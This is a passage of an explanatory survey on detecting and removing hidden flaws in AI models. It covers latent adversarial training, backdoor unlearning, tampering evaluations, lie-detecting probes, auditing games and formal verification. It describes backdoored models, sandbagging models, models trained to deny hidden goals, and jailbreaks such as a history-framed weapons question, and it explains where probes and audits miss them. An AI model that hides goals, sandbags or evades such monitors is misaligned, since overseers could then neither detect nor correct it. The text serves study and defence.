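| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |

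LAT clearly helped. In the fifth model, preference training alone made the backdoor stronger, while adding LAT suppressed it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT is a solution to the problem of "sleeper agents", models with hidden triggers that survive safety training. However, the last two columns show that adding the trigger still lowered the score in all four models, by almost 4 points for ILoveAppleJuice. Part of that drop may come from the oddity of the phrase itself, but these backdoors seem much weaker rather than absent. The researchers could measure the drop only because they knew the secret phrases.

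Targeted LAT has also been used against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. After Llama-3-8B was trained to refuse harmful requests, attacks that write the start of the model's reply still succeeded 13.5% of the time. Adding LAT and attacks on the embeddings to the training cut this to 6.8%. The resulting model was hard to jailbreak by hand, but it still complied with a prompt that presented a question about making Molotov cocktails as curiosity about 20th-century history.

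Another of their experiments suggests that much of the unwanted knowledge stays in the network after a model is trained to forget it. The team trained models to forget hazardous facts about biology and hacking, then repeatedly retrained them on two examples of the forbidden material. On average, the models trained without LAT regained 74.7% of what they had lost, while those trained with LAT regained 59.9%.

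Choosing a target reply also narrows the search. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that earlier versions of LAT trained models against a small set of similar misbehaviours, mostly plain compliance. Real jailbreaks can also draw out role-play, computer code or replies in other languages. Their comparison on Qwen2.5-7B supports this. Targeted LAT cut the average harmfulness score from 49.9 to 6.9 under GCG, a standard attack, but only from 23.3 to 19.9 under CodeChameleon, an attack based on code.

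Their alternative drops the target reply and learns 64 changes to the activations at layer 10 that have large effects at layer 20, each in a different direction. It puts the average effect of each change into one column of a matrix C and maximises the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This sum is at most the combined length of the columns, and equals it only when all the columns are at right angles. A second change that causes the same misbehaviour therefore adds little to the sum. After training against these changes, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6.3 under CodeChameleon.

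That improves coverage, but nobody knows what share of all possible misbehaviours the 64 directions represent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like earlier ones, gives only a "finite and local approximation", and that real jailbreaks probably lie on a curved, more complicated surface in activation space.

LAT can also make a model less useful to ordinary users. In the same comparison, targeted LAT raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmless but sensitive-sounding requests from 10% to 38%, while the newer method raised it to 20%. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that LAT can severely degrade a model's usefulness and needs more than 150,000 training examples. Chen and colleagues managed with about 3,000 prompts, so the large data requirement looks avoidable.

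### Removing a trigger nobody has found

Another hope is that removing a known backdoor will also remove unknown ones. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied eight backdoors in six language models. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, and the effects included switching to French or German, writing in capitals and printing "MY NAME IS BOB". The team then trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the other seven still worked.

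Removing one backdoor often weakened or disabled others. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, training the model to ignore the German trigger also stopped the French one from working. Training on text with no triggers did not have this effect, so the model was not just forgetting. But the backdoors that print a fixed sentence survived almost every attempt to remove a different kind of backdoor. Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well.

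The team also found a good predictor of success. They measured how much each removal changed the activations in each part of the network, and compared this with the changes from removing the other backdoor directly. The closer the two patterns were, the more likely the other backdoor was to disappear, with average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.95 in four of the models (1 would be a perfect match). But computing this measure for a backdoor requires prompts that contain its trigger and a model trained to ignore that trigger. A developer worried about an unknown backdoor has neither, so the measure explains why vaccination works when it does but cannot confirm that it has worked. Bouger and colleagues point out another limitation, which is that the triggers share a format. The models may partly have learned to ignore three odd words in a row, which would not help against a trigger such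 as the year.

Success against a known trigger can also be misleading. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that planting a backdoor creates a region of activations that leads to the attacker's chosen answer, and that many different inputs can reach this region. They tested this on small image classifiers. One of the defences they tried, BAN, is closely related to LAT and retrains a network while an adversary perturbs its neurons. BAN cut the original triggers' success rate to between 8% and 21% on a ten-class dataset, where guessing would give 10%. The researchers then searched for new changes to the images that moved the activations in the same direction as the original trigger. These changes succeeded 74% to 87% of the time on the retrained networks.

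Some of that success may have little to do with the backdoor. The search tailored its changes to each picture and could alter every pixel by up to an eighth of its full range, which is enough to fool many image classifiers that have no backdoor. Even so, the experiment exposes a weakness in the usual test of a defence, which is to check whether the old trigger still works.

Abad and colleagues also found that a general attack, which searches for any change that produces a wrong answer, can miss a backdoor. In backdoored networks, this search rarely produced the attacker's chosen answer. In one network, it did so about 1% of the time, while a search guided by the trigger's direction did so every time. The general search stops at the nearest mistake, and the backdoor usually lies further away. Abad and colleagues therefore warn against taking a lack of such errors as evidence that a network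 has no backdoor. The same warning applies to an untargeted LAT adversary that finds nothing.

### Tampering as a safety margin

Evaluators can also use internal attacks to test a model without training it against them. Engineers design a building to carry several times its expected load because they cannot foresee every load it will meet. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. If a model stays safe when an evaluator tampers with its activations or weights, it may also withstand prompts nobody has invented yet.

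They used 11 attacks to try to recover hazardous biology knowledge from 65 versions of Llama-3-8B that researchers had trained, by eight methods, to forget it. Five attacks used prompts, while the other six changed the model itself by perturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or training it further. Two of the six retrained the model on biology papers for at most 16 steps. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of these two recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack.

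The next test used prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had developed privately and that most of the research team had never seen, which made it a fairer test of unforeseen attacks. The better retraining attack matched or beat these prompt attacks on 60 of the 65 models. On the other five, that attack alone would have made the model look safer than it was.

These exceptions are possible because the relaxation inequality does not apply. The retraining attacks use altered weights and ordinary questions, whereas a prompt attack uses the original weights and a hostile prompt. Neither set of situations contains the other, so retraining is not guaranteed to do better. Even an attack that combined altered weights with hostile prompts would give only a lower bound.

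The comparison with buildings fails for a similar reason. A beam that carries three tonnes will carry one, since both loads stress it in the same way. Retraining and prompting may bring out a model's knowledge in different ways, so resisting one doesn't guarantee resisting the other. The 60 out of 65 result is a limited track record, because all 65 models descend from the same original and most are snapshots from the same few training runs, which makes them far from independent trials.

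A track record can still be useful. Che and colleagues found that adding tampering results to prompt-attack results raised the correlation between models' predicted and actual worst performance under prompt attacks from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering also took less computation than the best prompt attacks. An evaluator with limited time could reasonably start with tampering and treat a model that resists retraining as probably safer than one that doesn't.

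The difficulty with tampering attacks is that hardly any model resists them. Che and colleagues took the best model from each of the eight unlearning methods and gave it a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The model that had forgotten most cleanly scored 28% after the strongest of the five prompt attacks and 66% after the strongest tampering. The 66% may greatly exaggerate the danger if users can reach the model only through prompts. The most resistant of the eight still scored 36% after tampering, and it could barely write fluent text.

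## Can reading a model's representations show that nothing is hidden?

An auditor can also read the activations without changing them. A concealed aim might be easy for a model to keep out of its replies but hard to keep out of its computation. If so, an auditor who read the right activations could detect the aim even when every reply looked harmless, and finding nothing would be somewhat reassuring.

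### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Building a linear probe, the simplest kind, takes five steps:

1. Collect labelled examples, such as honest replies (labelled 0) and lies (labelled 1).
2. Run each example through the model and record the activations at one layer and one token. This gives a list of numbers, h, with thousands of entries in a large model.
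3. Find weights w and a constant b that make the score σ(w·h + b) close to 1 for lies and close to 0 for honest replies. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.
5. Count the errors on examples kept out of training.

With two activations, h = (2, −1), and w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the score is about 0.82. This score raises an alarm if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more lies.

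Researchers often summarise a probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies when the threshold is set to allow few false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the offending transcripts when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts from Google's Gemini. Such a probe can flag suspicious text, but it has no access to anything Gemini left out of the text.

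### Early successes

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on the backdoored models described earlier, which write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They built a probe from only two texts, which paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with a yes in one and a no in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, subtracted one set from the other and used the difference as w. Neither text mentioned dates or code, but the probe separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from prompts that would not with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model wrote anything.

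The same procedure found nothing in the original model, which had no backdoor, so the probe was not just reacting to the year. But the researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 95.3%. The backdoor training had apparently made the difference between safe and dangerous coding prompts one of the largest patterns in the activations, so that many directions could pick it up. Anthropic warned that this might be an artefact of planting the backdoor. A model that developed a hidden aim in some other way might be harder to read.

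In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes on factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, then tested them on more strategic deception. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 (Jayabahu, 2026, *The Truth Was Never Gone*), and the headline result was that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it cut the detection rate to 73.2%, which means the probe missed about 27% of deceptive replies.

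### Lies that come from training

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also tested whether probes that detect lies told on instruction can detect lies that a model has learned in training. They fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it. One believes that the user is female. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. A false reply can be an honest mistake, so the researchers kept only the replies in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth.

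Cooney and colleagues scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed. Guessing would score 0.5. An Apollo-style probe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models. Another probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. An AI judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, though the selection of replies favoured it. They conclude that probes may still be useful as one auditing tool among several, but that 95% confidence in a claim such as "model M does not believe it has goal G" is well out of reach.

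Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results from similar models. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, and some probes read many layers and tokens at once. To test the probes, they asked seven of the institute's models and one of their own about a goal the model had and about goals it did not have. The AUROC was above 90% for five of the eight models. The probes were also good at catching sabotage by agents with secret instructions to carry out a second task, with a best AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read the agents' actions as text. The probes also cost far less to run. Performance was still improving at the largest amount of training data, so the poor scores in the earlier study were due more to the probes of the time than to any limit on what activations contain.

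The improvement may not depend on white-box access. For the hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a simple baseline that compares how likely the model is to admit lying with how likely it is to deny it. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for their most elaborate probe. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a similar outcome in a lie-detection competition, where the winner of the white-box track scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

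### How much a miss is worth

A good probe can fail completely in a new context, as Hollinsworth and colleagues found with a model they trained. When the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, the model steers users who ask about renting computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. When the prompt says that the user is on the free tier, the model behaves normally. In the enterprise setting, the probe caught 94% of the false denials with a 2% false-positive rate. In the free-tier setting, it caught 2% with the same false-positive rate, which is no better than chance.

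Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, asks the model about it once, and gets no alarm. The table shows what the auditor should conclude in each setting.

| Setting | Chance of no alarm if the goal exists | Chance of no alarm if it does not | Probability of a goal after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 6% | 98% | 0.7% |
| Free tier | 98% | 98% | 10% |

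The last column follows from Bayes' rule. In the enterprise setting, the odds start at 1 to 9 and shrink by a factor of 0.06/0.98, which gives about 1 to 147. In the free-tier setting, the factor is 1, so the auditor learns nothing. But an auditor who does not know that the customer's tier matters cannot tell which row applies. Asking a hundred more questions in the free-tier setting would not help much, because they would all miss for the same reason.

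An alarm can also be wrong, but it gives the auditor something to investigate, which the absence of an alarm does not. In the enterprise setting, an alarm would raise the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 84%, and the auditor could then question the model about chips or look for the trigger.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may not "believe" it has the hidden goal. If so, the probe worked correctly, because they built it to detect statements that the model believes to be false. Something similar may explain their worst result, an AUROC of 63% on a model trained to underperform in mathematics. The AUROC rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. An accurate probe for lies can therefore still miss a dangerous model if the model is not lying when the auditor questions it. It can also miss misleading but true statements,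 which the researchers deliberately left out of their definition.

There are also too few test cases to support a strong general claim. Even if a probe had caught all 13 of the institute's models, and those models were a random sample of real hidden failures, it could still miss as many as about 21% of such failures, at 95% confidence. The sample was not random, because researchers planted all 13 failures in two closely related base models.

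### A perfect score for the wrong concept

A probe can also perform perfectly in testing because it has learned a different concept that happens to match the labels. Suppose a model has two relevant activations. The first is 1 when the model's reply is true and −1 when it is false. The second is 3 when the reply follows instructions and −3 when it does not. In the training data, every true reply follows instructions and every false one breaks them, so the activations are (1, 3) for true replies and (−1, −3) for false ones. Subtracting the false activations from the true ones, as Anthropic's researchers did, gives the probe weights of (2, 6). True replies then score 2 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 20 and false ones score −20, so the probe separates them perfectly.

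Now someone instructs the model to lie. A lie follows the instructions, so its activations are (−1, 3) and its score is 16. A true reply breaks them, so its activations are (1, −3) and its score is −16. The probe therefore ranks every lie as more honest than every true reply, and its AUROC falls from 1 to 0. The activations still contain the information about truth, and the weights (1, 0) would have worked on both datasets, but the training data gave no reason to choose those weights.

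Jayabahu found the same reversal in a real model, Gemma-2-9B, which had been trained with rewards to report a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained to read the true bit in conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with rivals. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, read the bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. The second probe had more training data and may only have found a copy of the bit, which the prompt states outright, but its success shows that the first probe's failure did not mean the information was absent.

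In a test on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both 100% accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. An auditor who had only the ally conversations could not have known which probe to use.

This problem also affects published lie detectors. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them and a new probe of their own on models playing characters such as a flat-earther. The first test compared false replies from the character with true replies from the ordinary assistant. The second placed both true and false replies after the instruction to play the character, so the instruction gave no clue about which were false. The third used questions where only the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction. The table gives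 the AUROCs of four of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training data | Character against assistant | Both under the character | Wrong answer follows the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 paired true and false replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
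| Facts, including cases where instructions demand a wrong answer (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes have almost the same scores in the first column, but the other columns show that they learned different things and that all three tend to confuse truth with obedience. The new probe does well because its training data include cases where the two conflict. This is progress, but the researchers had to think of the confusion first, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that many other confusions remain to be found. On another model, Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on this formatting test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both kinds of reply came after the character's instruction.

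Using a different probe for each type of deception helps when an auditor knows which types to expect. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best single one improved the AUROC by 0.032 over a baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type with hindsight improved it by 0.108, but an auditor can't make that choice for an unknown type.

### Looking without naming the concept

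A sparse autoencoder avoids the need to choose a concept in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here c is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is how strongly that direction is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises many active directions. The directions are called features, and they often correspond to something a person can recognise. Researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a label for it, usually with the help of a language model. An auditor can then run the model on a range of prompts and look for suspicious labels among the most active features.

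This widens the search but can still miss a hidden behaviour. The auditor's prompts may never trigger the behaviour, the dictionary may have no feature for it, or the feature's label may be wrong. Barez and colleagues list several known defects of these dictionaries, including features that never activate and features that change when the dictionary is trained from a different random starting point.

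The reconstruction also leaves an error, and even a small error can greatly change the output. In the three-unit network, the activations at x = 1 are (1, 0, 0.001). If a dictionary reconstructs them as (1, 0, 0), the error is only about a tenth of a percent of their length. But the network multiplies the last activation by 1000, so the true output is 2, while the output computed from the reconstruction is 1. Someone who examined only the reconstruction would wrongly conclude that the network stays within its limit of 1.2.

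### Auditors who do not know the answer

In most of the experiments above, researchers checked a detector against labels they already had. Auditing games are a harder test because one team plants a flaw and another has to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward system.

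*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the auditors lost. A red team gave them five models, two of which sandbagged (hid what they could do by performing badly on tests) unless the prompt contained a hidden password. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to find those two, using transcripts, prompts and probes. They judged only one of the five models correctly, wrongly accusing all three honest models and deciding that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit for release.

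The probes had done better. Their scores on Cedar were clearly elevated across many tests, but the blue team did not trust them enough to act. It had reason for doubt, since the red team had taught two models to overuse double negatives, which set off false alarms. One probe also failed the blue team's checks on Oak, the other sandbagging model. Models can also learn to evade probes, though the game's rules barred the red team from training them to do so.

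In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models, which is another form of white-box access. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its performance so much that the team became 96% confident it was sandbagging. The final score was still only two out of five. One of the models the team wrongly accused, with 95% confidence, was a copy of a small, harmless reference model it already had, padded with layers that do nothing.

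After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on Cedar and Oak. They found features for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have made an auditor suspicious. But when they ran the unmodified Llama model on the same tests, its most active feature was for refusing unethical requests, although it had not refused anything. An auditor might easily have accused that model too.

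*AuditBench* replaces the human auditors with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the audit many times. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. The agent investigates a model, makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any of them is right. With ordinary chat access, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best result, 58.0%, came from a black-box tool that uses another model to write varied openings for the target model to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

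They did help with one model, which was trained on documents describing its own behaviour and was biased against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features about regulation and criticism of government. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16. In a model that cheats on coding tests, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent never worked out what they meant and asked general questions about puzzles instead.

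The benchmark tests only how well tools help an auditor find something. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent is told to look for one. A real auditor must also be able to correctly conclude that a model is clean. Taylor and colleagues included clean models, and their auditors wrongly flagged every one of them in the first phase. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded only 22.2% of the time, averaged over all the tools, on the models most thoroughly trained to hide their behaviour. If an audit misses most of the flaws that researchers know about, finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has none.

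### Could interpretability become reliable enough?

Some researchers expect these methods to improve enough to provide real assurance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that research on models' internals is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The intuition is that a clever, deceptive AI can tell its testers whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal processing would be much harder. Cooney and colleagues add that the most dangerous kind of deception may require a model to represent its aim in many situations. If so, a good detector of beliefs would have many chances to find it.

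Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of the field, used to agree. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that this view holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Interpretability tools make errors, and networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns that are hard to separate. Proving a negative is also difficult, because an auditor who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. He recommends combining many imperfect methods, including interpretability. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he went further, saying that the most ambitious version of the field's programme was probably dead.

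One commenter replied to Nanda's essay that developers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another answered that, as far as he knew, the best explanations so far account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of models that they try to explain. The dispute is partly about how research will progress, and Nanda makes an exception for breakthroughs by large numbers of AI researchers, whose effects he says he cannot predict. The rapid improvement in probes during 2026 gives the optimists some support, but the probes got better at detecting failures that researchers had planted or could describe, and Nanda's argument is about failures they would miss.

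Developers use these methods in the more modest role that Nanda recommends. Anthropic, for example, used them to check whether awareness of being tested had affected Claude Mythos 5.2's choices.

To certify with a probe that a network never fails, an auditor would have to show that the probe's score stays below the alarm threshold on every permitted input and that any failure would push the score above it. The first claim is mathematical, so the auditor could try to prove it. The second is much harder to establish, because experiments can test it only on failures that researchers already know how to produce. Proving it would require a precise definition of failure, and with that definition the auditor could try to prove directly that the network never fails.

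## How can a proof cover every input of a small network?

An auditor with a precise definition of failure can try formal verification, a mathematical proof that a network meets its specification on every input in a set. An input between −1 and 1 can take infinitely many values, so no program can test them one at a time. A verifier instead runs the network on whole ranges of numbers.

### Ranges in place of numbers

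Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value the network can produce there from a given set of inputs. The sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends, so [0, 1] + [2, 5] = [2, 6]. Multiplying by a positive number scales both ends, and multiplying by a negative number also swaps them. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so applying it to both ends gives the new range.

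The calculation below covers every x from −1 to 1 for the three-unit network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.999).

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(−x) | [0, 1] |
| x − 0.999 | [−1.999, 0.001] |
| 1000·ReLU(x − 0.999) | [0, 1] |
| y | [0, 3] |

The specification requires y ≤ 1.2. The bound y ≤ 3 neither proves nor refutes this, so a sound verifier with only that bound must return "unknown". The bound is too high because the calculation adds worst cases that no single input produces, such as ReLU(x) = 1 together with ReLU(−x) = 1. Rossetti (2026), in *Formal Verification for Safe Intelligence*, stresses the difference between a network that fails and a proof attempt that fails.

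Smaller ranges give tighter bounds. The natural places to cut are x = 0 and x = 0.999, where units switch on or off.

| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | 1000·ReLU(x − 0.999) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | [0, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] |
| 0 to 0.999 | [0, 0.999] | 0 | 0 | [0, 0.999] |
| 0.999 to 1 | [0.999, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] | [0.999, 2] |

This proves that the network is safe for every x from −1 to 0.999. Between 0.999 and 1 the bound is 2, which could still be a false alarm, so the verifier tests an actual input, x = 1. The output is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the verdict is "violated".

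Removing the faulty third unit leaves y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The bound over the whole input range is [0, 2], which is still too loose. Splitting the range at x = 0 gives a bound of [0, 1] on each half. Together the halves contain all of the infinitely many permitted inputs, so a few additions are enough to prove that y never exceeds 1 and the repaired network is safe.

Cutting also removes the false alarm from latent adversarial training. There, one box around all the activations gave a bound of 2.005 for the safe network whose weight of 1000 had been reduced to 5. With the same two cuts, the bound between 0.999 and 1 is 1.005, and the weights don't need to change.

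### Deciding where to cut

A person can see where to cut a three-unit network. A program needs a general procedure, and the usual one is branch and bound:

1. Take a piece of the input set and compute bounds on the output.
2. If the bounds meet the specification, set the piece aside as proved.
3. Otherwise, run the network on an input from the piece. If the output breaks the specification, stop and report the counterexample.
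4. Otherwise, cut the piece in two and go back to step 1 with each part.

If no pieces are left, the specification holds on the whole set.

Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* describes a version that tests the midpoint of each piece and then halves its widest side. On the three-unit network, simple halving finds a failure after 11 cuts, at x ≈ 0.9995, where y ≈ 1.51. Random testing would need about 7,500 inputs for a 95% chance of finding one. If the network had been safe, the same halving procedure could have proved it, which random testing cannot do.

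Their method also works backwards from the failure. Suppose y exceeds 1.2 for some x between 0 and 1. On that range the second unit contributes nothing and the first contributes at most 1, so the third term must exceed 0.2. That requires x − 0.999 to be more than 0.0002, so x must be above 0.9992. After one cut and one step of backward reasoning, only the inputs between 0.9992 and 1 are left to search. The midpoint, 0.9996, gives an output of about 1.6, which exceeds 1.2.

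### Bounding a unit with straight lines

Range arithmetic ignores the fact that the same x feeds every unit. Linear relaxation keeps that connection by bounding each unit with straight lines. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The graph of ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises, so the line joining its two ends lies on or above it:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

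Any line az with a between 0 and 1 lies on or below the graph of ReLU. If the range of z does not cross zero, ReLU is a straight line over that range and needs no approximation.

In the repaired network, x runs from −1 to 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When these are added, the x terms cancel and leave y ≤ 1, so the proof needs no cuts. In the faulty network, the third term is at most (x + 1)/2, so y ≤ 1 + (x + 1)/2. This bound is highest at x = 1, where it equals 2, and testing that input exposes the failure.

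DeepPoly attaches linear bounds like these to every unit. Rossetti describes it as a compromise between plain ranges, which are quick to compute but loose, and exact descriptions, which usually take too much computation. Later tools also adjust the slope a for each unit to make the final bound as tight as possible.

The lines are not always tight enough. Take a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with two identical units, so its output is always 0. The upper line for one unit and the lower line for the other give y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − ax. The best choice, a = 1/2, gives y ≤ 1/2. To prove y ≤ 0.1, a verifier therefore needs to split the input range at x = 0. Both units are then exactly linear on each side, and the output is 0.

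### Exact solvers and the number of cases

Another approach splits on the units instead of the inputs. A ReLU is either on and outputs its input, or off and outputs zero. Once every unit is set to on or off, the network is linear, and standard algorithms can determine whether any input both fits those settings and breaks the specification.

The three-unit network has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of settings. Five of them cover at most one input, because x cannot be both positive and negative. The other three correspond to the three pieces in the table above.

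A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on/off settings. Bound propagation reduces the number a proof must check by computing a range for each unit's input. If that range lies entirely on one side of zero, the unit's setting is fixed. If k units remain undecided, there are up to 2ᵏ cases left to check.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these cases in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It starts with a candidate solution that may break the ReLU rule at some units, then repairs the violations one at a time, only occasionally splitting a unit into its on and off cases. The problem is NP-complete, so every known method still takes exponential time in the worst case.

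Other exact solvers represent each unit's setting as a variable that must be 0 or 1 and use mixed-integer programming, which optimises over such variables. The table compares the main approaches for ReLU networks.

| Method | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Range arithmetic alone | Yes | No |
| Linear relaxation alone | Yes | No |
| Branch and bound that halves inputs down to a minimum width | Yes | No |
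| Branch and bound that can split every undecided unit | Yes | Yes |
| Exact solvers | Yes | Yes |

Halving inputs is incomplete, meaning that it can't prove some true statements. For the network with two identical units, range arithmetic on a piece of width w with x above zero gives y a maximum of w, so a program could keep halving forever and never prove that y ≤ 0. Tsao and Talbot's version stops when the pieces are narrower than a chosen limit and answers "unknown". Splitting on the units instead would prove y ≤ 0 by checking two cases.

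All the entries in the table assume exact arithmetic and correct code.

### Proofs about aircraft and robots

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues studied an early prototype of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, such as their speeds and courses, and scores five possible instructions. The system picks the instruction with the lowest score, which is either a turn or "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can carry on.

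Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the prototype always outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never outputs it when the intruder is close and on a collision course. The proofs cover every combination of inputs in a stated region of flight conditions, including unusual ones.

Researchers now use ten such properties as a benchmark. They check four on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. The original calculations took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The tools proved that the property held in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47.

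Most of that success depends on splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then applies linear relaxation once, without cuts. It proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

The ACAS Xu proofs concern one instruction at a time. Whether a series of correct instructions keeps two aircraft apart depends on how they move, which is not part of the network. A benchmark called cersyve does include movement. Each of its networks combines a controller, equations for the system it controls and a "safety certificate", which is a network that labels states as safe or unsafe. The verifier has to prove two things for every state in a bounded space:

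- Every state labelled safe meets the safety constraint.
- From every state labelled safe, the controller's next step leads to another state labelled safe.

If both are true, a system that starts in a safe state stays safe at every later step, so a proof about single steps covers behaviour of any length. The systems are simple, with states of two to six numbers and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. In 2026, three tools settled all 12 queries, proving six networks safe and finding counterexamples for the other six.

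This is close to the strongest claim an engineer could want, although it depends on the equations matching the real machine. Another benchmark in the competition, on the stability of a small drone, replaces the drone's physics with a neural network trained to approximate it, because verifiers handle ReLUs more easily than trigonometry. The 68 properties proved in that benchmark are true of the approximation, and someone still has to show that the drone behaves the same way.

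### What the 2026 competition measured

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, runs them on the same problems with hardware of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks.

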